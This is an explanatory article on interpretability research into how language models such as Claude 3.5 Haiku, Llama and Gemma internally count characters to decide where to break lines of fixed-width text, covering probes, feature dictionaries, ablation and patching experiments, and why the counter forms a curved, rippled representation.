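# How language models keep track of position, remaining length and item counts while they write

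## What a model has to keep count of while it writes, and how researchers look for the counters

A language model writes by predicting one token after another, a token being a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. People often want text of a particular length, such as a line that ends before the margin, a sentence of twelve words or a list of five entries. The text the model reads doesn't include a running total of characters, words or items, so the model has to work out how much it has written and how much is left. Researchers in interpretability, the study of the inner workings of neural networks, have located several internal counters that track this and tested whether the models rely on them.

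A small example from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at the AI company Anthropic of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku, recurs in the research on line breaking. The text has a fixed width of 50 characters, so a newline comes before any word that would run past the fiftieth. The current line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters long. The next word, " aluminum.", needs ten more (a space, eight letters and a full stop). That would bring the line to 52, so the correct next token is a newline. In the archival edition of the study, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) pair this prompt with one in which the atomic number is 50 and the next word is " tin". That word fits because it brings the line to only 46 characters, so the line continues.

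Unlike a person writing on a card, who can see its edge, the model receives only a sequence of integers, one for each token, and these don't show how many characters each token has. To place a newline correctly, the model must have learned the length of each token in its vocabulary, add up the lengths since the last newline, work out the line width of the text, and subtract the current line's length from that width. It must also have a good idea of the next word before writing it, because the newline has to come first if the word won't fit.

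The model also has to infer the line width. Each earlier newline limits the width from both sides, because the word before the newline fit and the word after it did not. The first line of the aluminum prompt has 49 characters and the next line begins with "the", which would have needed four more, so the width is at least 49 and at most 52. The second line, at 47 characters, doesn't narrow this range. Because " aluminum." would still fit at a width of exactly 52, the two earlier lines make a break before it very likely but not certain. Gurnee and colleagues study how the model makes approximate use of the lengths of earlier lines, but leave open how close it comes to the best possible inference from these limits.

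### Elapsed, target and remaining

Three quantities are easily confused. The elapsed amount, e, is how much text there is so far. The target, T, is how much there should be in the end. The remaining amount, r, is T − e. For lines of text, the elapsed amount is the line character count, which is the number of characters since the last newline, including those of the current token. The target is the line width, and the remaining amount is the characters remaining. In the example, e = 42, T = 50 and r = 8, and the line must break because the next word needs more than 8 characters.

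Line width, characters written and characters remaining are related by simple subtraction, so any two determine the third. This makes it hard for researchers to tell which of them a model is tracking. If every line in a collection of texts has a width of 70 characters, the number remaining is always 70 minus the number written, and anything inside the model that tracks one tracks the other equally well. Researchers can separate the two only by using texts of different widths. Gurnee and colleagues made such texts by stripping all newlines from prose and putting them back at widths of 15, 20, 25 and so on up to 150 characters. Their first attempts had failed partly because they did not yet know to distinguish line width from character count, and so looked for a blend of the two that the model does not represent cleanly.

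Researchers can also separate these quantities by comparing different points in the answer. *LARFT* (2026), a paper on how models follow length instructions, examines a model's internal state at the first and last tokens of the answer. At the first token almost nothing has been written, so any information in the state about the final length must come from a plan or an expectation. *LARFT* interprets what it finds at the last token as a running count. This interpretation is less certain than the first, because the amount written by then equals the final length, and a plan kept since the start would look the same as a count.

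A model can count characters, tokens, words or items, and a count in one unit gives only a rough count in another. According to Gurnee and colleagues, the average token in Claude 3.5 Haiku's vocabulary has about 4.5 characters, but a line of ten short tokens has far fewer characters than a line of ten long ones.

Finally, a target may be stated, inferred or absent. The user may state it, as in the prompts used in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026), which request a sentence of, say, ten words that ends in "telescope". The model may have to infer it, as with line width. When someone asks an open question, the prompt sets no target length, but the answer will still have some length T. *How Much is Left?* (2026) examines whether a model's internal state at token t already carries information about T − t, the number of tokens remaining, which nobody can check until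 the model has stopped.

| Task | Unit | Elapsed | Target | Origin of the target | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-width text | Characters | Line character count | Line width | Inferred from earlier lines | Characters remaining |
| Sentence of a given length | Words | Words so far | Number in the prompt | Stated | Words still to come |
| List of five reasons | Items | Running item count | Five | Stated | Items still to come |
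| Answer to an open question | Tokens | Tokens so far | Length at which the model stops | Absent | Remaining token count |

### Where a count could sit inside a transformer

The models in these studies are transformers, which hold a long vector of numbers for every token in the input. At the start, this vector depends on the identity of the token and little else. The model then passes it through a stack of layers, each of which adds its output to the vector. Researchers call the vector the residual stream. They call its values at a given moment activations, and they look for counters in these activations. By the last layer, the vector at the current token contains what the model needs to predict the next one.

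Each layer has two kinds of component. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's vector separately, while attention heads move information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each head has two parts. The QK part (for "query" and "key") determines which tokens the head draws on. It multiplies the current token's vector by one matrix to get a query, multiplies each available token's vector by a second matrix to get a key, and scores each token by the inner product of the query and its key. Softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The OV part (for "output" and "value") determines what the head copies. It applies another linear transformation to each token's vector, and the head uses the weights to take a weighted sum of the results.

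Because its attention weights sum to one, a head produces a weighted average rather than a total. A head that spread its attention evenly over the ten tokens of a line could output their mean length, but that output would not show that there were ten. The architecture therefore has no ready-made counter, but it provides a natural way to compare two counts, since an attention score is an inner product between a vector at the current token and a vector at an earlier one. Claude 3.5 Haiku uses certain heads to compare the character count of the current line with the width of an earlier line.

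### Reading a quantity, and showing that the model uses it

The most common tool for finding a counter is the linear probe. Researchers run the model over many texts, record the activation vector x at some layer for each token, and fit weights w and a constant b so that w·x + b comes as close as possible to the true count. They then test the probe on new text. They often report its accuracy as R², the share of the variation in the count that the probe accounts for, where 1 is a perfect score. A variant treats each count as a separate category. Gurnee and colleagues, for example, trained a classifier with 150 categories, one for each character count from 1 to 150.

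A successful probe shows that the information is there and that a simple formula can extract it, but it shows less about how the model stores it. After layer 1 of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a linear probe recovers the line character count with an R² of 0.985. Gurnee and colleagues warn that this does not prove the model stores the count as a position along one straight line, because a linear probe can also recover it from a curve that bends back and forth while drifting in one direction.

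A more serious limit is that a probe can read a quantity the model doesn't use. An activation vector is long, and a regression will draw on any combination of its numbers that happens to correlate with the answer. The number of tokens since the last newline correlates strongly with the number of characters, so a probe for characters could score well on a model that tracked only tokens. *How Much is Left?* compares its probe with two simple baselines, a predictor that always gives the same value and a countdown that starts from the estimate at the end of the prompt and subtracts one per token. A probe that beats both has found information in the activations beyond a typical length and a starting estimate. But no baseline can settle whether the later layers use what the probe reads.

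Probes also have the practical weakness that the researcher must name the quantity beforehand, which sparse dictionary methods do not require. A sparse autoencoder learns a large collection of directions d₁, d₂, d₃, … and approximates every activation vector as a weighted sum of them, x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, while training pushes nearly all of the weights to zero. A crosscoder does the same for several layers together. Each direction, with its weight, is a feature, and a good one is active for a recognisable kind of input, such as tokens that stand between 35 and 55 characters into a line. Researchers can also use the features to build an attribution graph, an estimate of which features affected which others on one prompt. Gurnee and colleagues used such a graph of the aluminum prompt to find separate features for the current position, the width of the previous line and the distance to the limit,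 after they had made almost no progress by probing and patching without it.

However, features need interpretation, and the obvious interpretation may be wrong. The same researchers found dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to newlines, and could not tell them apart by reading the passages that activated them. They saw the differences clearly only when they plotted each feature against the exact count in the synthetic texts. A dictionary also splits a continuous quantity into separate features, so someone who looks at them only individually may miss that together they trace a single curve.

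Principal component analysis, or PCA, is better suited to seeing the curve. It finds the direction in which a set of vectors varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. To study a counter, researchers average the activations of all tokens that share a count, do this for each count, and apply PCA to the averages. If a few directions account for nearly all the variation, the averages lie in a low-dimensional subspace, and researchers can plot their path. Averaging removes everything else that differs between tokens, so the path can be smooth even when the model's estimate for a single token is noisy. Like a probe, PCA also doesn't show whether the model uses the count.

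To show that a model uses a counter, researchers have to interfere with the model. In an ablation, they remove something, such as an attention head or the part of each activation vector that lies in a certain subspace, and measure how much worse the model predicts. The results can be hard to interpret, because a subspace may hold other information besides the count, so that removing it worsens predictions for unrelated reasons, and a model may still predict well without a head because other heads do similar work. Gurnee and colleagues therefore compared removing the counting subspace with removing a random subspace of the same size. They also scored newlines separately from all other tokens, since removing a counter used for line breaking should worsen predictions of newlines and hardly affect the rest.

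Patching is more pointed. Instead of deleting an activation, researchers replace it with one from another run, or shift it towards another value, and see whether the behaviour changes to match. To alter the count at the end of the aluminum prompt, Gurnee and colleagues computed

a_patched = a_original − μ_original + μ_c

where a is the activation and μ_c is the average activation of all tokens whose count is c. The operation takes out what is typical of a count of 42, puts in what is typical of a count of c, and leaves the rest of the vector alone. If the text is unchanged and yet the model now breaks the line as it would at count c, the patched activations carry a count on which the prediction depends. They applied the change at the last two tokens, with the count for the earlier token six characters lower, so that the two would not contradict each other.

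Even a clean patching result applies only to the prompts, layers and tokens that the researchers tried, and it does not rule out a second counter elsewhere. But patching can show whether the model uses a count, which a probe cannot, so the strength of a claim about counters in language models depends mainly on whether anyone has done such an experiment.

### Counters in earlier networks

Researchers were looking for counters before the transformer existed. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, studied long short-term memory (LSTM) networks, which process text one step at a time and carry a set of memory cells between steps. At each step a cell multiplies its old value by a "forget" gate and adds a new contribution, c_t = f·c_{t−1} + i·g, so in principle a single cell can count by changing a little at every step and resetting at a newline.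 The researchers trained these networks to predict the next character of *War and Peace*, in a file with a carriage return about every 70 characters, and of the Linux kernel source code. They coloured the text by the values of individual cells and found one that tracked line length, starting high after each newline and slowly falling until the next.

Karpathy and colleagues also had some behavioural evidence. They compared the LSTM with a 20-gram model, which predicts each character from the previous 20, too few to show where a 70-character line began. The LSTM predicted carriage returns distinctly better, so it probably tracked its distance from the last one. The cell is an obvious candidate for how it did this, but the researchers did not alter the cell to see whether the line breaks moved. Because the lines were nearly constant in length, a value that falls from high to low could represent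 either characters used or characters left. Counting characters was also easier for this network than for a modern model, because it read one character per step and could simply count steps.

A year later, Shi, Knight and Yuret (2016) reported units that track length in neural translation systems. These systems are given no target length, and a suitable length depends on the sentence being translated.

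Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019), in *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting*, trained very small recurrent networks on strings of balanced parentheses, where the network must predict at each step whether a closing parenthesis is possible. This takes a counter that goes up with each opening parenthesis and down with each closing one, switching between the two any number of times. LSTMs with three hidden units, trained on strings of up to 50 characters, made no errors on strings of 52 to 100 characters in nine of ten runs and a single error in the tenth. Even one hidden unit was enough in practice. All the networks did badly with two kinds of bracket that had to nest correctly, because that requires storing the order of the open brackets as well as their number. These results show that training can produce a counter, but they are little evidence about transformers, which have no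 cell to carry a total forward and must rebuild any count from the vectors of earlier tokens.

Researchers found line breaking in a transformer almost by accident. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that language models acquire their abilities in discrete units. They looked for these units in the smallest model in Pythia, an openly available family. It has about 70 million parameters, 19 million of them outside the token embeddings. For each of 10,000 tokens that the model predicted correctly and with confidence, they computed the gradient, which describes how small changes to the parameters would alter the model's error on that token. Tokens with similar gradients probably depend on similar mechanisms, so the researchers grouped the tokens into 400 clusters by gradient similarity. One cluster consisted of newlines in fixed-width text.

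Michaud and colleagues set the number of clusters to 400, so it isn't a count of the model's skills, and they say that the clusters give examples of skills without explaining how any of them works. Still, the cluster suggests that fixed-width text is common enough in training data for a tiny model to learn where the lines end. That made line breaking an attractive subject for Gurnee and colleagues, who argue that a model's mechanisms are likely to be crisper for tasks it performs often and well. The character counter they later found in Claude 3.5 Haiku takes up six dimensions of the residual stream, whereas the recurrent network of 2015 seemed to use a single cell.

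## How the character position in a line is represented

The line character count appears within the first few layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Gurnee and colleagues describe it as a family of features, a small subspace, a curve within that subspace, and the output of a set of probes, which are all views of the same object. The researchers found the count through the features, and the subspace was the most convenient for experiments that interfere with it. The curve and the probes helped them work out how attention heads build and use the count.

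### Texts of many widths

All four descriptions come from the prose that the researchers rewrapped at 28 widths between 15 and 150 characters. Each newline goes at the last word boundary that keeps the line within the width, so most lines stop a little short. At a width of 40, for example, the Gettysburg Address begins with lines of 34, 40, 39 and 37 characters.

On 200 passages wrapped at widths from 20 to 140 characters, Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted newlines in the right places with high probability by the third line. Even with the exact length of every line, it would still make some mistakes, because it also has to predict the next word, and a wrong prediction can be longer or shorter than the actual word.

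Because the texts have a range of line widths, researchers can tell whether a feature tracks the characters written so far or the characters left in the line. A feature that responded to having ten characters left would be active at character 40 in text of width 50, at character 90 in text of width 100 and at character 140 in text of width 150. Its average activity at each line character count, taken over all the texts, would be low and spread out. A feature with one clear hump in this average is therefore tracking the characters written so far.

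### Ten features with overlapping ranges

The features come from a 10-million-feature crosscoder. Two of them looked like position features on "called", the last word of the aluminum line. One seemed to respond when the line character count was between 35 and 55, the other when it was between 45 and 65. These ranges are rough, since the count at "called" is 42, which is outside the second range. To find more position features, Gurnee and colleagues computed every feature's average activation at each count and looked for smooth profiles that changed strongly with the count. They found ten such features in layers 1 and 2.

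Each of the ten features becomes more active as the line approaches a certain length, then less active as the line grows past it. Their ranges overlap, so two features are active at most character counts. As the line grows, one of the two weakens while the other strengthens. Their relative strength indicates how far through the overlap the line is, which allows ten features to represent 150 different counts.

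Features for positions later in the line also cover wider ranges of characters, a pattern Gurnee and colleagues call dilation. The model therefore represents position more precisely near the start of a line than at character 130.

Gurnee and colleagues compare the features with place cells, neurons in rats, mice and other mammals that fire when the animal is in a particular spot. On a straight track, different cells fire along different stretches, so the set of active cells indicates where the animal is. The features' widening ranges also have a biological parallel, since brains represent large numbers less precisely than small ones. The researchers grant that these analogies are imperfect. One difference is that a place cell is a physical unit that an electrode can record, whereas a crosscoder feature is a direction identified by an analysis method. The similarity suggests that overlapping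 detectors are a good way to encode a continuous quantity, but it is much weaker evidence that brains and language models compute position in similar ways.

Gurnee and colleagues compared dictionaries of three different sizes and found features with very similar ranges in each, including the gradual widening. Earlier work had raised the possibility that a larger dictionary would instead divide the same curve into more and more features with ever narrower ranges. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the start of the line, where the count is near zero, is a natural starting point for the features.

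Although the ten features mainly follow the character count, some features of this kind also reflect the width of the text. Three features covered roughly the same part of the line, from about 20 to 45 characters, but one was active at every line width, another was more active in wide text, and a third was more active close to the end of the line.

### A curve in six dimensions

To describe the representation without relying on a dictionary, the researchers averaged the activations after layer 2 at each character count from 1 to 150, then applied PCA to the averages. Six directions account for 95 per cent of their variance.

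Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the count using more than one direction, but far fewer directions than there are counts. If it stored the count as a distance along a straight line, a single direction would hold nearly all of the variance. If it gave every count its own independent, equally strong direction, the variance would spread evenly over 149 directions, and the best six would hold only about 4 per cent.

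In the six-dimensional subspace, the averages for successive counts lie next to each other and form a continuous curve. The curve resembles a helix in the first three principal components and has a more complicated twist in the other three. Nearby points on the curve represent similar counts, so one can estimate the count at a single token by projecting the token's activation onto the subspace and finding the nearest point on the curve. Gurnee and colleagues treat the length of the projection as a measure of the model's confidence.

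To check that the curve and the ten features agree, they also rebuilt each token's activation from those features alone, averaged the rebuilt vectors at each count, and plotted the averages in the same six dimensions. The resulting curve followed the original closely, apart from slight kinks near the directions of the individual features. The ten features therefore capture most of the information about the count in the average activations.

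### The probes, and why a good linear fit does not imply a straight line

Averages can hide variation between tokens, but logistic probes show how well the count can be recovered from individual tokens. Each count c from 1 to 150 has its own weight vector, and the dot product of that vector with the activation x gives a score for that count. Softmax turns the 150 scores into probabilities. After layer 1, the probes' estimates had a root mean squared error of 5 characters. Like the features, probes for higher counts respond to wider ranges of counts. Each probe also responds weakly to some counts far from its own, an effect known as ringing. The top six directions capture 82 per cent of the variance of the 150 weight vectors, which again suggests that the count is represented in a small subspace.

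An error of 5 characters is large for this task. In the aluminum line, the next word overruns the width by two characters, and in the version with " tin", the word fits with four to spare. If the model relied on its estimate after layer 1, it would often get such cases wrong. The estimate becomes more precise in the following layers, where probes for neighbouring counts overlap less.

The linear probe's R² of 0.985 and the error of 5 characters indicate similar accuracy. If the collection contains equal amounts of text at each width, the counts have a standard deviation of about 33 characters. The probe leaves 1.5 per cent of their variance unexplained, so its typical error is about 33 × √0.015, or roughly 4 characters.

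A made-up counter shows how a linear probe can fit so well when the count does not lie on a straight line. Let the vector for count c have three coordinates:

(cos(2πc/150), sin(2πc/150), c/150)

As the character count c goes from 1 to 150, the point travels once around a circle while climbing steadily by a distance of about one. A linear probe can recover every count exactly, with an R² of 1, by multiplying the third coordinate, the height, by 150 and giving the other two zero weight. But the variance of the height is only about 1/12, while that of the circular motion is about 1, so the direction the probe uses accounts for less than 8 per cent of the variance in the vectors.

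The confusion arises because a probe's R² measures only how well the activations predict the count. To show that the count lies on a line, one would have to predict the activations from the count and find that a single direction accounts for how they change. The principal component analysis tests this, and in Claude 3.5 Haiku one direction is clearly not enough.

The attention heads that detect the end of the line use the bends in the curve, which a straight-line description leaves out. Someone who relied on the linear fit might therefore look for the wrong mechanism, such as a component that compares two numbers by subtracting one from the other.

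### Removing the count and replacing it

The evidence so far shows that the activations contain the character count. To test whether the model uses it, Gurnee and colleagues first removed it by setting to zero the part of each activation that lay along the top principal components of the 150 averages, at a single early layer. The model's predictions became much worse where the next token was a newline and changed little elsewhere.

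Removing a subspace can also remove other information, but Gurnee and colleagues argue that this risk is smaller here. Features can share directions most easily when each is rarely active, but the character count is active almost all the time, so other features are less able to share its directions. The ablation result supports this argument, because removing the subspace should have harmed the prediction of ordinary words if it also held a lot of information about grammar or topic.

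Ablation still leaves open what the model takes from the subspace. The damage to newlines would look much the same if the model needed only a crude signal that the line was getting long. The replacement experiment is more informative because it gives the model a particular count: it subtracts the average activation for the true count and adds μ_c, the average for another count c. Suppose one wants the model to act as though only 20 characters of the aluminum line had been written. At "called", where the true count is 42, this gives

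a_patched = a_original − μ₄₂ + μ₂₀

The word before it, "also", ends at character 35. Gurnee and colleagues always gave it a count six lower than the one they gave to "called", so its patched activation is a_original − μ₃₅ + μ₁₄. (The real gap is seven characters, but the difference is well within the counter's error.)

The text has a width of 50, so a model with an accurate counter would now behave as if 30 characters remained. The word " aluminum." needs ten characters, so it should follow without a newline. By the same arithmetic, the word fits for values of c up to 40, and a newline should come first from c = 41.

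Gurnee and colleagues tried a range of values for c and made each replacement at three adjacent early layers. They did it once with the complete average vectors and once with only the part inside the six-dimensional subspace. The second version amounts to

a_patched = a_original + P(μ_c − μ₄₂)

where P is the projection onto the six directions. Everything outside them stays as it was. Even this small change was enough to alter whether the model broke the line, so the six directions carry a count that its decision depends on.

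This evidence is strong, but it has two limits. First, the replacement experiment used only one prompt, although the ablation covered the larger collection of texts. Second, swapping μ₁₀ and μ₁₃₀ might also slightly change the model's representation of line width, because μ₁₃₀ averages only over texts at least 130 characters wide, whereas μ₁₀ includes texts of every width. This effect is probably small, because Claude 3.5 Haiku represents line width mainly at the newline tokens, which the replacement did not change.

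### The same counter in open models

Claude 3.5 Haiku's weights are not public, so outside researchers can't repeat these experiments on it. Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, looked for the counter in models with public weights, including GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and Qwen3. They took 1,000 web documents that contained no newlines, wrapped them at 150 characters, and labelled each token with the number of characters since the last newline.

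Some tokenizers combine a newline with spaces or other characters, so Sinii and Balagansky counted any token containing a newline as a line break. They measured accuracy as how often the model's most likely next token was a line break at places where a line should end. Because the measure covers only those places, it does not penalise a model for breaking lines too early.

GPT-2 did badly at every size, scoring 12.3 to 19.7 per cent. Pythia improved sharply, from 36.1 per cent with 160 million parameters to 63.8 per cent with 410 million. Gemma 2 scored 71.1 to 78.1 per cent and Gemma 3 scored 63.9 to 75.1. The smallest Qwen3 model scored 39.0 per cent, and those with 1.7 billion parameters or more scored 60.7 to 67.8. GPT-2 models also gave newlines less probability where a line should end. Their combined probability for all tokens containing a newline averaged 0.05 to 0.10, compared with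 0.39 for Pythia-410m and 0.58 for Gemma-2-9B.

The largest GPT-2 model has several times as many parameters as Pythia-410m but scored 44 percentage points lower, so size alone cannot explain which models learn to wrap text. Sinii and Balagansky think the training data matter more, in particular how much wrapped text they contain. This is plausible, but the comparison can't establish it because the two model families also differ in their tokenizers and in how they encode token order. A proper test would train the same architecture on different data.

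Next they fitted a linear probe for the count at every layer. For each model, the table gives the layer where the probe worked best and the share of the variance of the average activations that lies in the first three principal components at that layer.

| Model | Best layer | Probe R² | Variance in three components | Newline accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% | 12.3–19.7% (whole family) |
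| Pythia-160m | 3 | 0.744 | 95.4% | 36.1% |
| Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% | 63.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0.791 | 97.1% | Not given |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% | 62.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% | 77.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18 | 0.491 | 98.2% | 63.9–75.1% (whole family) |

All the models except GPT-2 have smooth, ordered curves in a small subspace, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku does. The counter appears later in the open models than in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and it is never clearest in the first two layers. It also seems to need fewer dimensions, since three hold nearly all of the variance, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku needs six to reach 95 per cent. This could be a real difference between the models, or it could result from using text of only one width.

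The probes are also much less precise than the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku. If counts are spread evenly from 0 to 150, their standard deviation is about 43 characters, so Llama's R² of 0.791 corresponds to a typical error of about 20 characters, and even Gemma-2-9B's 0.868 to about 16. A model that relied on such an estimate could hardly place a newline correctly, so the models presumably have better information about position than a linear probe at one layer can recover.

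A model whose character position can be probed more accurately isn't necessarily better at breaking lines. The probe for Pythia-160m is slightly more accurate than the one for Pythia-410m, yet the larger model finds the line ends nearly twice as often. The probe for Gemma-3-4B is poor, but other models in its family break lines well. A small model might track character position fairly well and still fail to infer the line width or predict the next word.

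Sinii and Balagansky also found position features in dictionaries other researchers had published: Llama Scope for Llama, Gemma Scope for Gemma 2, and a set of sparse autoencoders for GPT-2. They ranked the features by how much their average activity varied with the character count. Many were most active at one part of the line and less active on either side. One Llama feature peaked near character 62 and one Gemma feature near character 69. In each model, the peaks of the top 20 features covered almost the whole line, although those in GPT-2 were less distinct and clustered more towards the ends.

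A language model wrote short descriptions of these features from passages that activate them. The descriptions often sounded reasonable but missed the features' connection to position. As in Claude 3.5 Haiku, only plots of the features' activity against the count made their role clear.

For Llama and Gemma 2, the span of the selected features' directions also contained almost all of the curve. Sinii and Balagansky showed this by projecting the full average activations onto that span. The corresponding result for Claude 3.5 Haiku is stronger because Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt the curve from the features' activity, which shows that the features also respond in the right amounts.

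In their reproduction, Sinii and Balagansky describe their probe results as correlational and did not test whether the models use the information the probes detect. They also used only one line width, so a feature that peaks at character 62 could equally be a feature for having 88 characters left. The probe results are ambiguous in the same way.

### Testing the counter in Llama

*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), a study from the interpretability company Goodfire and several universities, reports a causal test for one of these models, Llama-3.1-8B. The study measures line-break errors in characters. For example, if the model predicts a newline after 130 characters in text of width 150, and the next word would have added eight, the break is 150 − 138 = 12 characters too early. Over widths up to 300, Llama's breaks were off by 13.5 characters on average.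 The errors were larger in wide text and when the model had seen only a few earlier lines.

Todd and colleagues found much the same counter as Sinii and Balagansky. The best linear probe was again at layer 5, with an R² of 0.86, and three principal components accounted for 96.8 per cent of the variance of the average activations. Removing those three directions at layer 5 raised the average error at a width of 150 from 7.6 to 22.5 characters, while removing three random directions had almost no effect. Like Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama therefore needs something in this subspace to break lines properly.

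They also removed three other directions, taken from probes. One probe predicts the count, and the other two predict the sine and cosine of an angle that grows with it, so together they describe a helix. Without these directions, Llama broke lines about as well as before within the range of counts used to fit the probes, and got worse only in wider text. So Llama needed the directions along which its average activations varied most, but could largely do without the ones from which researchers could read the count. Probe training picks the directions that best predict the count, but the later layers may rely on others that carry much of the same information.

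Todd and colleagues next tried to improve the counter by training a low-rank adapter, a small set of additional weights, while keeping the original model fixed. The training only moved the average activations for each count, as measured by the three probes, towards an ideal helix; it didn't reward correct newlines. The average error fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 for an adapter trained directly on the text.

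This is unusual evidence that the count matters for line breaking, since the model improved at the task with no training on its output. But it is weaker evidence that the helix or the three directions matter. Training the adapter to make the count easier to predict with a linear probe reduced the error almost as far, to 7.9. Building a helix in three random directions still reduced it to 10.6. When the researchers copied the improved helix coordinates into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9. Most of the benefit must therefore have come from other changes that the training made to the activations.

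Todd and colleagues fitted their probes and found their principal components in text of width 150, so their results also don't distinguish characters written from characters remaining. Given the evidence from Claude 3.5 Haiku, they more likely reflect characters written, especially at such an early layer. Applying a probe fitted at width 150 to text of width 80 would be a simple test. Forty characters into a line, the probe should give 40 if it tracks characters written and 110 if it tracks characters remaining, because in its training text 40 characters remained only at position 110.

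## Why the counter is a curve and not a straight line

Claude 3.5 Haiku stores the count along a curve that bends through six dimensions of the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues explain the curve as a compromise. A straight line, the simplest option, would need only one dimension but couldn't keep 150 counts far enough apart. A separate direction for every count would use too many dimensions. A curve in a few dimensions largely avoids both problems.

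### What the alternatives would cost

If every count had its own direction, any two counts would be equally easy to tell apart, but the counter would occupy 150 dimensions of a vector that also has to carry the grammar, the topic and the likely next word. The counter would also be fragile, because the model's estimate is often off by a few characters. If the vectors for 42 and 43 had nothing in common, a component that responds to 43 would not respond at all to an estimate of 42.

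On a straight line, neighbouring counts have almost the same vector, which makes them hard to tell apart. If the counts lie on a ray from the origin, spaced evenly and far enough apart to be distinguished despite noise, the vector for 150 is 150 times as long as the vector for 1. Transformers handle such a range of lengths badly, partly because they rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each component reads it. After rescaling, mainly the direction of a vector matters. Seen from the origin, a straight line covers at most 180 degrees, so neighbouring counts are on average no more than 1.2 degrees apart.

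Bending the line relaxes the trade-off. The table compares four idealised ways to place 150 counts so that neighbours are δ apart. In the third, the path goes round three circles at once, each in a separate plane. It goes round the first circle once, the second twice and the third three times.

| Arrangement | Dimensions | Length of the longest vector |
|---|---|---|
| Ray from the origin | 1 | 150δ |
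| One circle | 2 | about 24δ |
| Three circles at once | 6 | about 11δ |
| A direction for every count | 150 | about 0.7δ |

In every arrangement except the ray, all the vectors have the same length, so rescaling them doesn't erase the count. Six dimensions provide most of the separation between counts that 150 would, because each extra bend fits a longer curve into the same space.

Gurnee and colleagues also argue that a curve helps the model compare counts. An attention head compares two counts through an inner product, which would just multiply them if each were a single number. A line of 42 characters in text of width 50 would then score 42 × 50 = 2,100, and so would a line of 30 characters in text of width 70, although the first has 8 characters left and the second has 40. With a curve, a head can rotate one count before comparing it with the other, so the score can peak at a particular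 difference.

If the capacity argument is right, a smaller range of counts should need fewer dimensions. This seems to hold for the number of characters remaining. The researchers measured it only below 40, and two directions account for 92 per cent of the variance in that range. The open models, whose curves take up about three dimensions, also gave less precise probe readings than Claude 3.5 Haiku. Both observations fit the argument, but neither is a controlled test. A better test would be to train similar models with different amounts of room in the residual stream and see whether the curves change.

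### Ringing in a small example

Squeezing a curve into few dimensions causes ringing, where the similarity between two counts falls as the gap between them grows, then partly recovers. Twelve points on a circle, like the hours on a clock, are enough to show why.

Suppose the similarity of two hours on a clock, measured as the inner product of their vectors, should be 1 for an hour with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring hours and 0 for all other pairs. Each row of the 12 × 12 matrix of these similarities is the row above shifted by one place, which makes the matrix circulant. The eigenvectors of a circulant matrix, the independent patterns that add up to it, are always waves around the circle. Here the waves with k cycles have the eigenvalue 1 + cos(30°·k), which measures how much they contribute. For k = 0 to 6, the eigenvalues are 2, 1.87, 1.5, 1, 0.5, 0.13 and 0.

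Each wave from k = 1 to k = 5 comes as a cosine and a sine, so an exact version needs eleven dimensions. The best version in five keeps the constant term and the waves with one and two cycles. The similarity between two points d hours apart then becomes

s(d) = (1/12) · [2 + 3.73·cos(30°·d) + 3·cos(60°·d)]

The third column of this table shows the similarities divided by s(0) = 0.73, so that each point again has a similarity of 1 with itself. The last column comes from keeping only three dimensions.

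| Hours apart | Desired similarity | In five dimensions | In three dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.11 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.16 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.03 | −0.21 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.15 | −0.30 |

In five dimensions the similarity turns negative at three hours apart, is lowest at four and is positive again on the far side of the clock. The desired pattern has a narrow peak, which takes both fast and slow waves to build. Without the fast waves, the slow ones no longer cancel away from the peak. This is a truncated Fourier series, and engineers see the same ripples when they remove the high frequencies from a signal with a sharp edge. Going from five dimensions to three removes the rebound but makes neighbouring hours harder to tell apart, because their similarity rises to 0.91.

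Gurnee and colleagues used a larger version of this construction, with 150 dimensions cut to five, to explain the ringing they saw in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The ringing appears in the similarities between the average activations, between the probe vectors and between the directions of the crosscoder features. They also compared probes trained after each of the first four layers. The central peak narrowed and the secondary peaks rose from layer to layer, as the construction predicts when the model estimates the count more and more precisely.

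In the Fourier version, a single matrix can also slide the whole curve along itself, because moving every hour on the clock forward by one is a rotation by 30 degrees in the plane of the one-cycle waves and by 60 degrees in the plane of the two-cycle waves. Most tightly bent curves don't allow this kind of shift, which the boundary heads depend on to detect the end of the line.

Unlike the hours on a clock, real counts have a beginning and an end. They also show dilation, which means that the features' ranges widen at higher counts. The clock can't produce dilation because it treats all twelve hours alike. Even so, Gurnee and colleagues found that Fourier waves account for at most 10 per cent less of the variance in the character-count curve than the same number of principal components, the directions that account for the most variance. One possible explanation for dilation is that an estimate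 summed over more tokens collects more error, so narrow ranges late in the line would be of little use.

### A simulation without a language model

To see whether ripples also arise without Fourier analysis, Gurnee and colleagues simulated a closed chain of 100 points on the surface of a sphere in six dimensions. Each point attracts its six nearest neighbours on either side and repels all the others. The researchers chose six to match the error of the character probes. With some friction, the points settle into a rippled curve whose similarity matrix has two rings.

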